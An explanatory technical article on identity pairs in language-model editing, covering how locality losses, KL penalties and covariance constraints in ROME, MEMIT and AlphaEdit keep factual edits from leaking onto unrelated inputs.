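# Identity pairs in model editing: training an edit to change nothing else, and measuring its side effects

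## What is an identity pair, and what problem does it solve?

Model editing changes how a trained neural network behaves on chosen inputs without retraining it from scratch. A targeted edit is meant to change the network's behavior on those inputs and no others. This is hard because the weights that produce one answer also help produce many others. One remedy is to train the edit on some examples whose answers should change and a sample whose answers should stay the same. Each example in the second group is called an identity pair. It consists of an input and the unedited model's output on that input, which serves as the training target, so the correct change is zero.

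### How a language model produces text

Most work on model editing concerns language models. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write a longer text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

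Most language models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the results of two computations to each vector (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into next-token probabilities.

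The weights are the numbers in the matrices that do this work. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. Activations are the vectors the model computes while processing a particular input. An edit can change either. Changing a weight affects every later input that passes through it, while intervening on activations overwrites part of a vector during a run.

The second matrix in an MLP, W, takes in a vector k and returns the vector Wk. Meng and colleagues call k the key and Wk the value. They treat the matrix as a lookup table, in which the key encodes a subject (the Eiffel Tower, say) and the value encodes properties the model has stored about it. This is a hypothesis about how transformers work, though edits based on it have been quite successful.

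### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Models get some facts wrong from the start, and other facts go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Full retraining would fix that, but it is very expensive. A hand-written rule that overrides the model on the problem question costs little, but *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) points out that it fails as soon as someone rewords the question. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples, usually adapts a model to a new task. Editing has a narrower aim, which *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes as fixing problems left over from the original training without otherwise changing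 the model.

In the standard example, Meng and colleagues changed a small set of weights in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A good edit of this kind would have these effects.

| Prompt | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris | Rome |
| Where would I go to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome |
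| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | Italy |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris |
| How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | 330 metres | 330 metres |
| What is 17 + 25? | 42 | 42 |

The edit scope is the set of inputs on which the model's behaviour should change. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), the scope covers every input whose true answer the edit affects, including paraphrases and logical consequences. The question about the country is therefore in scope, even though the edit didn't mention Italy. The questions about the Louvre, the tower's height and the sum are untargeted inputs, meaning that they lie outside the scope and the edited model should treat them as before.

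The boundary isn't always this clear. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for methods that try to change one attribute of an entity inside a model while leaving its other attributes alone, which it calls isolation. *SAEBench* (2025), which includes the same test, illustrates isolation with a model that places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language people speak there. Someone reasoning through the consequences of the move might well expect Japanese. Neither choice is a mistake, so whoever makes the edit has to decide where its scope ends, and can record that decision by including the language question in the identity pairs or leaving it out.

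Four terms describe how an edit turns out:

- Edit strength, or efficacy, is how fully the intended change appears on in-scope inputs. Does the model now put "Rome" first, and by how much?
- Generalisation is how far the change carries over to in-scope inputs that played no part in making the edit. In Meng and colleagues' demonstration, a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin led the edited GPT-J to treat Rome as the destination.
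- Specificity, or locality, is how well behaviour on untargeted inputs survives. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) measures it as the share of unrelated inputs on which the model's prediction is the same as before the edit.
- Leakage, or a side effect, is a change on untargeted inputs that the edit caused, such as the Louvre turning up in Rome. The related term "knowledge leakage" appears in *BetaEdit* (2026) for unintended disturbance of knowledge that an edit was meant to preserve.

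It is easy to make an edit strong if its side effects are ignored. Meng and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-J with 2,000 false facts. After plain fine-tuning of a single layer, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited statements and 96.6% of their paraphrases. They also tested prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, these prompts would be about other sights in Paris. The correct answer was more probable than the new one on only 10.3% of these prompts, compared with 83.0% in the unedited model, so fine-tuning had changed most of the neighbouring facts too.

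Limiting how far each weight could move brought the neighbourhood figure back up to 78.6%, but success on paraphrases fell to 47.9%, so the edit had come closer to memorising a single sentence. This isn't too surprising, because a cap on the size of a weight change contains no information about which inputs the change should affect, whereas identity pairs provide some.

### The same format, with a different target

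Mazzia and colleagues define an edit pair as an input and a desired output that differs from what the unedited model, f₀, gives. For example, the input "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" could have the target "Rome". Their locality set consists of inputs outside the edit's neighbourhood, each with f₀'s output as its target. These are identity pairs, such as "The Louvre is in the city of" with whatever f₀ produces. Making one takes no human labelling, because running f₀ gives the target.

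All the identity pairs for one edit make up its identity set. This set can only be a sample of the untargeted inputs, because *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that there are too many to check, possibly infinitely many. The hope is that keeping the model's outputs unchanged on the sample will also keep them unchanged on the rest.

In the general form given by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, an edit minimises a sum:

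error on the edit pairs + λ × error on the identity pairs

The number λ sets the weight of preservation relative to the strength of the edit. Before the edit, the error on the identity pairs is zero because the model is being compared with itself. The error grows only when the edit changes the model's behavior on those inputs.

### Measuring "the same" with KL divergence

A language model's output is a whole list of probabilities, so "the same output" needs a measure. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

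KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

where the sum runs over the outcomes i.

Take the Louvre prompt and lump the possible next words into two outcomes, "Paris" and "anything else". Suppose the unedited model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives 0.6 and 0.4. Then the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

If the edited model had given 0.88 and 0.12, the result would have been about 0.002, and with 0.9 and 0.1 it would have been zero. "Paris" is still the most likely answer at 0.6, so a test that checked only the top answer would find no leakage, even though the KL divergence is sizeable.

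Swapping the order of the two distributions in the example changes the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.311. Mitchell and colleagues put the unedited model first and Hewitt and colleagues put the edited model first, so raw KL figures from different papers are not always comparable. Either order gives zero when the edited model matches the original.

### Three forms of identity pair

The most direct form keeps the model's output distribution fixed. Mitchell and colleagues train small auxiliary networks that turn a requested correction into a weight change. Their training loss includes the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the edit on an unrelated input, such as a question about which team Messi plays for. Meng and colleagues use a prompt much closer to the edit. While searching for a value vector that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they penalise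 changes in how it continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.

Another form keeps a single layer's output for a given key unchanged. If an edit adds a matrix Δ to the weights W, the layer's output for key k goes from Wk to Wk + Δk, so "no change" means Δk = 0. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which collects "preserved keys" from a background corpus and penalises the squared size of Δk over all of them. *AlphaEdit* (2024) instead projects the edit so that Δk should be zero for the keys of the preserved knowledge. This form suits edits computed with a formula rather than a training loop.

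The layer form is the stricter requirement. If only this matrix changes, and Δk is zero at every token of a prompt, then nothing later in the network can change for that prompt. But the network's output can stay the same even when the layer's output changes, because later layers may cancel out the change or be unaffected by it.

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, uses both forms and takes its stored keys from Wikipedia text. In the GPT-J test above, it succeeded on 99.1% of paraphrases and scored 78.9% on neighbouring subjects, so it kept the specificity of the capped fine-tuning without the loss of generalisation. This result can't be attributed to identity pairs alone, because ROME also differs from fine-tuning in where it intervenes and how it computes the change.

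The third form applies when a network's output is the same kind of object as its input, as in image editing. If nothing should change, the correct output is the input itself. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) describes a model trained to insert or remove a finding, such as fluid around the lung, in a chest X-ray on request. In 10% of the training examples, the instruction is empty and the target is the original image, x → x. This stretches the definition a little, since the target is the source image rather than an unedited model's output, but the correct change is still zero.

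Afaq and Raza also added a separate loss that penalizes any change the editor makes when the instruction is empty. When they removed it, unintended changes rose from 0.8% to 2.1% of 2,400 requests, and fully valid edits fell from 93.5% to 92.5%. The effect is modest, though this editor has other protections, including a mask that copies original pixels back outside the edited region. Removing the loss that rewards the requested change did far more harm. Protected regions were slightly closer to the original than in the full system, but only 77.8% of edits were valid. Identity pairs need to be combined with examples that require a change, because an editor that always returned its input would satisfy every pair and be useless.

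### Why ordinary training data is not the same thing

An identity pair takes its target from the unedited model's own output, even when that output is wrong. Suppose the unedited model gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 300 metres. The identity pair's target is also 300, which trains the model to keep that answer. Mixing ordinary, correct examples into the training would not give the same protection, because an example with the target 330 would push the model to change its answer. That correction may be worthwhile, but it is a different edit.

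This mismatch is common. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from the part of ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, that researchers use to test specificity. Only about 33% of the model's answers agreed with the dataset's. They were studying evaluation, but the mismatch would also affect training. Using the dataset's answers as targets would train the model to change its answers to the other two thirds of the questions, when the edit is supposed to leave those answers unchanged.

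Training on a label can change the model even when the model already answers correctly. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 for the Louvre, the usual training loss on the label "Paris" is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and training reduces that loss by pushing the probability toward 1. An identity pair that uses the model's full distribution as its target starts at zero loss, so training on it alone would not change the model.

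Research on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, uses both versions. *TOFU* (2024), an unlearning benchmark, defines a "retain set" of data that the model should still handle well. One of its methods trains on the retain set's labels, while another minimises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives formulas for the same two options. Only the KL version uses identity pairs, though both versions may train on the same texts.

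Taking targets from the model also preserves its mistakes. Muratore and Mathis (2026) openly accept this in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, whose method overwrites part of a model's activations. When the variable they are changing is irrelevant to a prompt, the target is the prompt's original reading, "a no-op", which they take from the frozen model even where its answer is wrong.

### One device, several names

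The literature has no single term for this. Some names refer to the inputs, some to the loss, and some to the property the loss is meant to ensure.

| Name | Where it appears | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Locality loss | Mitchell and colleagues | Output distribution on an unrelated input |
| Locality set | Mazzia and colleagues | Output on inputs outside the edit's neighbourhood |
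| Preserved keys, preserved knowledge | Yang and colleagues; *AlphaEdit* | One layer's output for stored keys |
| Reference set | Yang and colleagues | Output distribution on sample inputs |
| Retain set | *TOFU*; *Negative Preference Optimization* | Output distribution, in the KL versions only |
| Isolation | *RAVEL* | Answers about an entity's other attributes |
| No-op target | Muratore and Mathis | The model's original reading of the prompt |
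| Null-instruction reconstruction | Afaq and Raza | The input image itself |

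## Why does asking for no change keep an edit narrow?

Many different edits to a weight matrix can install the same fact. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the MLP matrix that editing methods usually change turns a key of 6,400 numbers into a value of 1,600. The matrix has about ten million entries to adjust, but a new fact determines only the 1,600 numbers in the value for one key. Edits that install the fact all produce that value for the target key, but they can differ on other keys. Identity pairs are a way of choosing among these edits.

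### The smallest edit leaks in proportion to overlap

Let k be the target key, v the value the matrix W should return for it, and Δ the edit. The edit must satisfy (W + Δ)k = v, or equivalently Δk = r, where r = v − Wk is the shift the edit has to produce.

With nothing else to go on, a sensible choice is the Δ with the smallest sum of squared entries:

Δ = r kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is the key laid out as a row, and kᵀq is the dot product of two keys, which multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. It is large when the keys point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. The effect of this edit on any other key q is

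Δq = r × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

The edit pushes every key's value in the same direction, r, and only the amount varies. If r moves the Eiffel Tower towards Rome, it also moves other subjects towards Rome, in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the tower's. This is why, when a fact edit leaks, the model so often gives the new answer to questions about other subjects.

In a toy example, each key is two numbers and each value is one number. An edit is a row (a, b), which shifts the value for a key (x, y) by ax + by. The edit should shift the value for the target key (1, 0) by 1 and leave the value for a bystander key (0.8, 0.6) unchanged. The smallest edit that shifts the target's value by 1 is (1, 0), but it also shifts the bystander's value by 0.8.

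### Adding an identity pair

At the level of one layer, an identity pair for a key p requires Δp = 0. One way to apply it is to keep the target exact and add a penalty for moving p:

minimise ‖Δ‖² + λ‖Δp‖², subject to Δk = r

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. In the toy example, the target fixes a = 1, so only b is free and the quantity to minimise is 1 + b² + λ(0.8 + 0.6b)². Setting its derivative to zero gives b = −0.48λ / (1 + 0.36λ), and the leak onto the bystander is

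0.8 / (1 + 0.36λ)

The table shows the result for several penalty weights, along with the shift on two keys that nobody listed.

| Penalty weight λ | Edit | Size of edit | Shift on target (1, 0) | Shift on bystander (0.8, 0.6) | Shift on unlisted (0.87, 0.5) | Shift on unlisted (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −0.35) | 1.06 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.69 | −0.35 |
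| 10 | (1, −1.04) | 1.45 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.35 | −1.04 |
| Exact constraint | (1, −1.33) | 1.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.33 |

The constraint also protects the key (0.87, 0.5), which it did not include, because that key lies close to the bystander. A sampled identity set relies on this effect.

But the constrained edit shifts (0, 1) by −1.33, which is more than it moves the target, while the smallest edit didn't shift (0, 1) at all. To cancel the shift on the bystander, the edit had to use the second coordinate, so its effect on every other key now depends on that coordinate too. The key (0.87, −0.5) overlaps with the target exactly as much as (0.87, 0.5) does, yet the exact constraint raises its shift from 0.87 to 1.54. An identity pair protects the key it lists and similar keys, but it can increase the shift on others.

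Listing (0, 1) as well would prevent the edit from working, because in two dimensions an edit with no effect on (0.8, 0.6) or (0, 1) has no effect on anything, including the target. Keys of 6,400 numbers allow far more exact constraints, but still fewer than 6,400 independent ones, and an ordinary sample of text easily produces more keys than that. Real editors therefore have to allow some leakage on the sample, and are designed to keep the total small.

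### From one bystander to a covariance matrix

With preserved keys p₁, …, pₙ, the problem becomes

minimise ‖Δ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δpᵢ‖², subject to Δk = r

The square matrix C = Σ pᵢpᵢᵀ combines all the keys. Each entry is the product of two coordinates of a key, summed over all the keys, so it is large where the two coordinates tend to be large together. Model-editing researchers call C the uncentred covariance of the keys, because the ordinary covariance subtracts their average first. Some papers divide the sum by n, which only rescales λ.

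The penalty Σ‖Δpᵢ‖² equals the trace of ΔCΔᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries). The whole quantity to minimise is then the trace of ΔAΔᵀ, where A = I + λC and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers introduces a vector μ for the condition Δk = r, and setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

ΔA = μkᵀ, so Δ = μkᵀA⁻¹

Substituting this into Δk = r gives μ = r / (kᵀA⁻¹k), and therefore

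Δ = r kᵀA⁻¹ / (kᵀA⁻¹k)

This is the smallest edit again, with A⁻¹ inserted after each kᵀ. The leak onto another key q is now r × (kᵀA⁻¹q) / (kᵀA⁻¹k), so it depends on the overlap between k and q after A⁻¹ reweights it.

A⁻¹ rescales the target key separately along each eigenvector of C. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions that together describe how the preserved keys are spread out. If s is the total squared length of the preserved keys along one of these directions, A⁻¹ multiplies the target key's component in that direction by 1/(1 + λs). This multiplier is close to zero where the preserved keys have large components and 1 where they have none. The edit therefore responds mainly to the parts of the target key that preserved keys rarely share. For example, the Eiffel Tower's key might have one component common to every Paris landmark and another that hardly any other subject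 has, and the constrained edit would depend mainly on the second.

The individual keys have dropped out of the formula, leaving only C. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a general version of the problem and shows that the result covers the editors described below. A program can therefore process the reference text once, store C and use it for every later edit. But the formula doesn't mark any preserved key as more important than another, so a rare but vital key counts for little in a sum over thousands of ordinary ones. The choice of reference text also matters because the edit is free to use any direction that the text never uses.

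### Three editors, one problem

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all install facts by changing MLP matrices, and each solves a version of this problem. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) made the connection explicit for ROME and MEMIT.

**ROME** installs one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues take the target key from the last token of the subject's name, averaging it over 50 short random prefixes so that it doesn't depend on one context. They find the new value by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model gives the desired answer. The update is then

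Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

which is the formula derived above in the limit of very large λ, where the penalty on preserved keys swamps the penalty on size. It is a rank-one update, meaning a single column times a single row.

Meng and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that training had already made W the best least-squares fit to a set of stored keys and values, and then adding one more pair. Gupta and colleagues derived the same edit without that assumption. They required only that the new matrix return what the old matrix returned for each preserved key, which is an identity pair at the level of one layer.

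ROME was about as specific on GPT-2 XL as on GPT-J. Across 7,500 false facts, the correct answer for neighbouring subjects was more likely than the false one 75.4% of the time after ROME edits, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after plain fine-tuning. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. With two other editing methods, the edited model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. The unedited model had wrongly called Millikan an astronomer, and it still did after the ROME edit, which is the right result because the edit wasn't about him.

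**MEMIT**, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, installs thousands of facts together. It replaces the exact requirement on the new facts with another squared error. If K holds the new keys as columns, R holds the shifts they need, and C now stands for the average of pᵢpᵢᵀ rather than the sum, then

Δ = R Kᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

A typical λ is 15,000, so the preserved text carries as much weight as 15,000 ordinary keys, while each new fact counts once.

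For a single fact, this formula gives the ROME edit multiplied by a number below one, so the edit is weaker but has the same direction. How much weaker depends on λ. Gupta and colleagues' experiments fit this well. They made 1,000 single edits with MEMIT and 1,000 with a more stable variant of ROME, changing only one layer. On GPT-2 XL, both methods succeeded on about 98% of paraphrases and scored about 75% on neighbouring subjects. On the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, MEMIT scored lower than ROME on paraphrases (91.7% against 96.7%) and higher on neighbouring subjects (82.8% against 80.8%), as one would expect from a weaker edit in the same direction.

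Softening the target makes more difference when there are many facts, because fitting two new facts with similar keys and very different values exactly requires a huge edit. Gupta and colleagues built an exact version for batches, called EMMET. It has to invert a matrix that was often numerically unstable, so they added a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, which gives up strict exactness. EMMET then performed much like MEMIT on batches of up to 10,000 facts.

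MEMIT also divides each change among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Editing one layer alters the keys that later layers receive, so the method edits the layers from lowest to highest and recomputes the keys after each one. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with real facts from ZsRE, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6%.

**AlphaEdit** replaces the penalty with a projection. The matrix P removes every component a preserved key could have, so an edit of the form ΔP has no effect on preserved keys, whatever Δ is. The directions P keeps form the null space. In the toy example, the only direction perpendicular to the bystander is (0.6, −0.8), and the multiple of it that shifts the target by 1 is (1, −1.33), the exact solution from the last row of the table.

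To find P, *AlphaEdit* computes C from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and keeps the eigenvectors of C that are orthogonal to the preserved keys. It then fits the new facts within the space those eigenvectors span, with a mild penalty on the size of the edit. A separate penalty discourages changes to the outputs for keys from earlier edits, so each installed fact becomes an identity pair for the next round.

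Real keys use every direction at least a little, which is a problem for the step that keeps the unused directions. *BetaEdit* points out that C typically has full rank, so the true null space contains only the edit that does nothing. AlphaEdit therefore treats any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. Below that cutoff, the only term in its objective that discourages disturbing preserved keys is the general penalty on size. *BetaEdit* measured the total change in the layer's output for preserved keys over 2,000 edits to Llama 3. AlphaEdit's change was never zero and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT does not guarantee zero change. *BetaEdit* proposes keeping the projection and adding the old penalty back.

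The methods are most clearly similar when the edit adds a single new fact. Each method's effect on another key q then reduces to a measure of how much q overlaps with the target, though the measure differs by method.

| Method | Leak onto key q is proportional to | New fact | Preserved keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit | kᵀq | Exact | Ignored |
| ROME | kᵀC⁻¹q | Exact | Squared change minimised |
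| MEMIT | kᵀC⁻¹q | Approximate | Squared change penalised with weight λ |
| AlphaEdit | kᵀPq | Approximate | Main directions projected out |

### Does the covariance term do the work?

The table suggests a direct test, replacing C⁻¹ in ROME with the identity matrix. This removes the identity pairs (which are unrelated to the identity matrix, despite the name) and turns ROME back into the smallest edit.

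Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran this test on a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The edit still worked, in that the target token rose to fifth place among the model's predictions, but the swap also promoted the token seventy times as far everywhere else. In this model, the covariance term provided nearly all of the specificity.

Oskin also compared ROME with an edit that rewrites one spare unit of the MLP. A unit multiplies the layer's input by one row of weights, applies an activation function, and outputs a fixed vector scaled by the result. The comparison used the loss on held-out text, which is the average of −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats.

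| Edit at layer ten | Target token reaches | Added loss on held-out text | Target's rank elsewhere, relative to its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spare unit | Top ten | 0.0016 nats | 1.02 |
| ROME update, value from a formula | Top ten | 0.0681 nats | 0.81 |
| ROME update, value from gradient descent | First place | 0.611 nats | 0.80 |

At equal strength, the single-unit edit did about a fortieth of the damage. An added loss of 0.0016 nats lowers the model's typical probability for the correct token by about 0.2%, while 0.0681 nats lowers it by about 7% and 0.611 nats by about 46%. In the last column, a figure below one means the token moved up the rankings where it shouldn't have.

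The activation function is a likely reason for the gap. A unit writes almost nothing when the input doesn't drive it, whereas a rank-one change to W acts on every key that overlaps even slightly with the target. Oskin advises using the covariance term where a unit can't be silenced easily enough to keep the edit local. Unlike the rank-one update, the single-unit edit uses up a unit.

In the last two rows of the table, the target's rank elsewhere is almost the same, but one edit added nine times as much loss as the other. A test that only checked for the new answer in the wrong places would have rated them as equally specific. The two edits aren't matched for strength, so part of the extra loss may come from one being stronger.

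This evidence comes from one small model edited near its top, while ROME usually edits a middle layer. In contrast, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that the covariance term is redundant. In Qwen2.5-7B, the keys of different subjects were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one, so the toy bystander's was 0.8.) At 0.04, even the smallest edit would shift a bystander by only 4% of the target's shift. Their editor, which uses the identity matrix, scored 63.3% on locality, compared with 63.8% for a similar editor with the covariance term and 64.3% for the unedited model.

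They also found that the covariance term makes the edit more sensitive to rephrasing. Rephrasing a prompt changes its key slightly, and C⁻¹ magnifies any change along a direction that is rare among preserved keys. Replacing C⁻¹ with the identity matrix cut the resulting deviation in the layer's output from 26.1 to 17.4. In the toy example too, if a paraphrase turns the target key into (1, 0.1), the smallest edit still shifts its output by 1, but the exactly constrained edit shifts it by only 0.87.

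These results don't have to conflict. The formula for the smallest edit implies that the covariance term is nearly useless unless bystanders overlap with the target. Liu and colleagues tested several facts about one subject at a time and scored locality on benchmark questions, while Oskin tracked a token's rank throughout ordinary text. An average cosine of 0.04 between subjects could also hide a few close neighbours, where leakage would be worst.

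In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) found that keys share enough structure to make removing it worthwhile. They collected the keys of 10,000 entities, identified the directions that were active for most of them, and subtracted those directions from the target key before computing the edit. They argue that constraining only Δ, as AlphaEdit does, still allows unintended changes through the key and the value. The formulas support this for the value, because every leak is proportional to r. Park and colleagues also restrict the value to two directions tied to the old and new answers, and they report much higher specificity than AlphaEdit's.

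### Prompts that share a key

No choice of C can separate two inputs with the same key, because an identity pair on that key would require Δk = 0 while the edit requires Δk = r. Nearly identical keys can be separated, but only with a large edit. If a bystander of length one has cosine similarity c with the toy target, the edit that protects it exactly has size 1/√(1 − c²). This size is 1.67 for the original bystander, 2.3 at a similarity of 0.9, and 7.1 at 0.99.

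This situation is common because editors in this family take the key from the subject's last token. Liu and colleagues found average similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 between the keys for a fact stated as a sentence, asked as a question and phrased as an instruction. This stability helps an edit carry over to paraphrases, but it also makes other facts about the subject hard to protect. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" is an untargeted input, but its key at "Tower" is likely to be very close to the one being edited. ROME's other identity pair, on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is a", can still help where keys coincide because it acts on the choice of value.

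Negation gives an extreme case. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes edits that change an actress's mother tongue from French to English. Afterwards, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editors tested failed this way on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues suspect that editing encourages shortcuts that link a name to an answer regardless of the words in between.

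Part of the explanation may simply be that tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so the word "not" can't affect anything computed at "Darrieux". The prompts with and without "not" have the same key there, so the edit adds the same shift to both. The model could only treat them differently at later tokens and layers, and the formula for Δ contains no information about how it should.

### Why a guarantee at one layer doesn't cover the output

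AlphaEdit is designed to leave the layer's output unchanged, which would leave the model's answers unchanged too, but in tests the answers do change. Llama 3's score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9% after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got 69.0%. They also found that the score fell from 83.4% to 75.7% on GPT-J and from about 78% to 66% on GPT-2 XL. The projection still helped, since Llama 3 scored 51.6% with MEMIT in the original study.

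The approximate null space accounts for some of the gap. The guarantee also covers only the keys used to build the projection and combinations of them, which may not include a neighbouring subject's key. Suresh and Hariharan add that the editor must have picked the right token and module, and that AlphaEdit computes the projection only once, from a fixed sample. When a model is edited at several layers, a small side effect at the lowest layer changes the keys arriving at the next, so those keys may drift from the sampled ones.

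The size of a leak at the edited layer is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. Oskin added a vector to the model's activations before layer three and tracked the resulting change through later layers. The change had a cosine similarity with the original vector of 0.89 one layer later, but only 0.25 nine layers later, so by then nearly all of it was the network's response to the vector, in directions that none of Oskin's fitted maps predicted.

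A disturbance can also have little effect until something later in the network uses it. In another test, Oskin wrote a vector at layer eight, and the rank of an unrelated token improved by a factor of only 1.1. After Oskin installed a unit at layer ten that responded to the vector, the same disturbance at layer eight improved the token's rank by a factor of 3.5.

Kwon and colleagues show that giving more weight in the penalty to errors that later layers would amplify has no effect when the edit must hit its target exactly, as in ROME. For a single fact, this is because every leak is the same vector r multiplied by some number, so reweighting the entries of the output scales all the leaks by the same factor and doesn't change the best edit. To account for the later layers, the penalty must be computed from the model's final output, and minimizing it generally has no closed-form solution.

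## How is the constraint built into edits trained by gradient descent?

Gradient descent finds the weight change in small steps, whereas a closed-form editor calculates it with a formula. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The method works for any loss the program can differentiate, so the identity pairs can protect the model's final output instead of the output of a single layer.

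Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ the edited ones, and p₀ and p_θ the output distributions they produce. With KL divergence as the measure of preservation, the general loss from the first section becomes

L(θ) = L_edit(θ) + λ × average of KL( p₀(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x) ) over the identity set

The edit term L_edit is usually the negative natural log of the probability that the edited model gives the new answer, averaged over one or more in-scope prompts.

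### A penalty that starts out flat

The KL term has its minimum value of zero at θ₀, so its gradient there is also zero, and training on identity pairs alone leaves the model unchanged.

The logits show the same thing. These are the scores a language model computes for each token, which the softmax function then turns into probabilities. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to token i's logit is

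p_θ(i) − p₀(i)

The derivative is zero for every token while the edited and original models agree. If an edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.6 on the Louvre prompt, the derivative becomes −0.3, and the next step pushes the logit for "Paris" back up.

Since the penalty has no slope at θ₀, its effect near that point comes from its curvature. For a small weight change Δ, written as one long vector,

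KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, take an input x from the identity set, draw an output y from the unedited model's own distribution, and let g be the gradient of ln p_θ(y|x) at θ₀. F is the average of ggᵀ over many such draws. Since ΔᵀggᵀΔ is the same as (gᵀΔ)², the penalty is large when Δ would noticeably change the log-probabilities of outputs the model is likely to give. A weight change that has no effect on them costs nothing, however big it is.

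Yang and colleagues derive this approximation for edited weights. It requires that the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and that no token's probability is exactly zero, which softmax guarantees. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) applies the same expansion to a change in the model's final activations.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) approximates the penalty as half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.88, the gap between its logit and the alternative's shrinks by 0.205. The formula gives ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.205² = 0.0019, close to the true divergence of 0.0020. For a drop to 0.6, it gives 0.144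 when the true value is 0.226, so the approximation is accurate only for small changes.

The covariance penalty in closed-form editors is also quadratic. According to *CrispEdit* (2026), many existing editors solve a more conservative version of this curvature-penalized problem, because they constrain a layer's output rather than the model's output.

*CrispEdit* also penalises a Bregman divergence on a sample of text instead of the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss usually still has some slope at θ₀, because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum. The Bregman divergence subtracts the loss's starting value and its linear part, so its slope at θ₀ is always zero. For the usual next-token loss, with the linear part taken in the logits, the divergence equals KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) exactly, whatever the correct label was.

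### Soft targets and hard labels

The full distribution p₀ is a soft target. A hard label assigns probability 1 to a single answer, such as the model's top choice. The derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is then p_θ(i) − 1. On the Louvre prompt this is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 before any edit, so training on hard labels changes even a model that already answers correctly.

If an edit has lowered the probability of "Paris" to 0.6, training on either kind of target raises it again. The derivative is −0.3 for the soft target and −0.4 for the hard label. Hard labels can therefore limit leakage, but they also make the model more confident on inputs whose outputs are supposed to stay the same.

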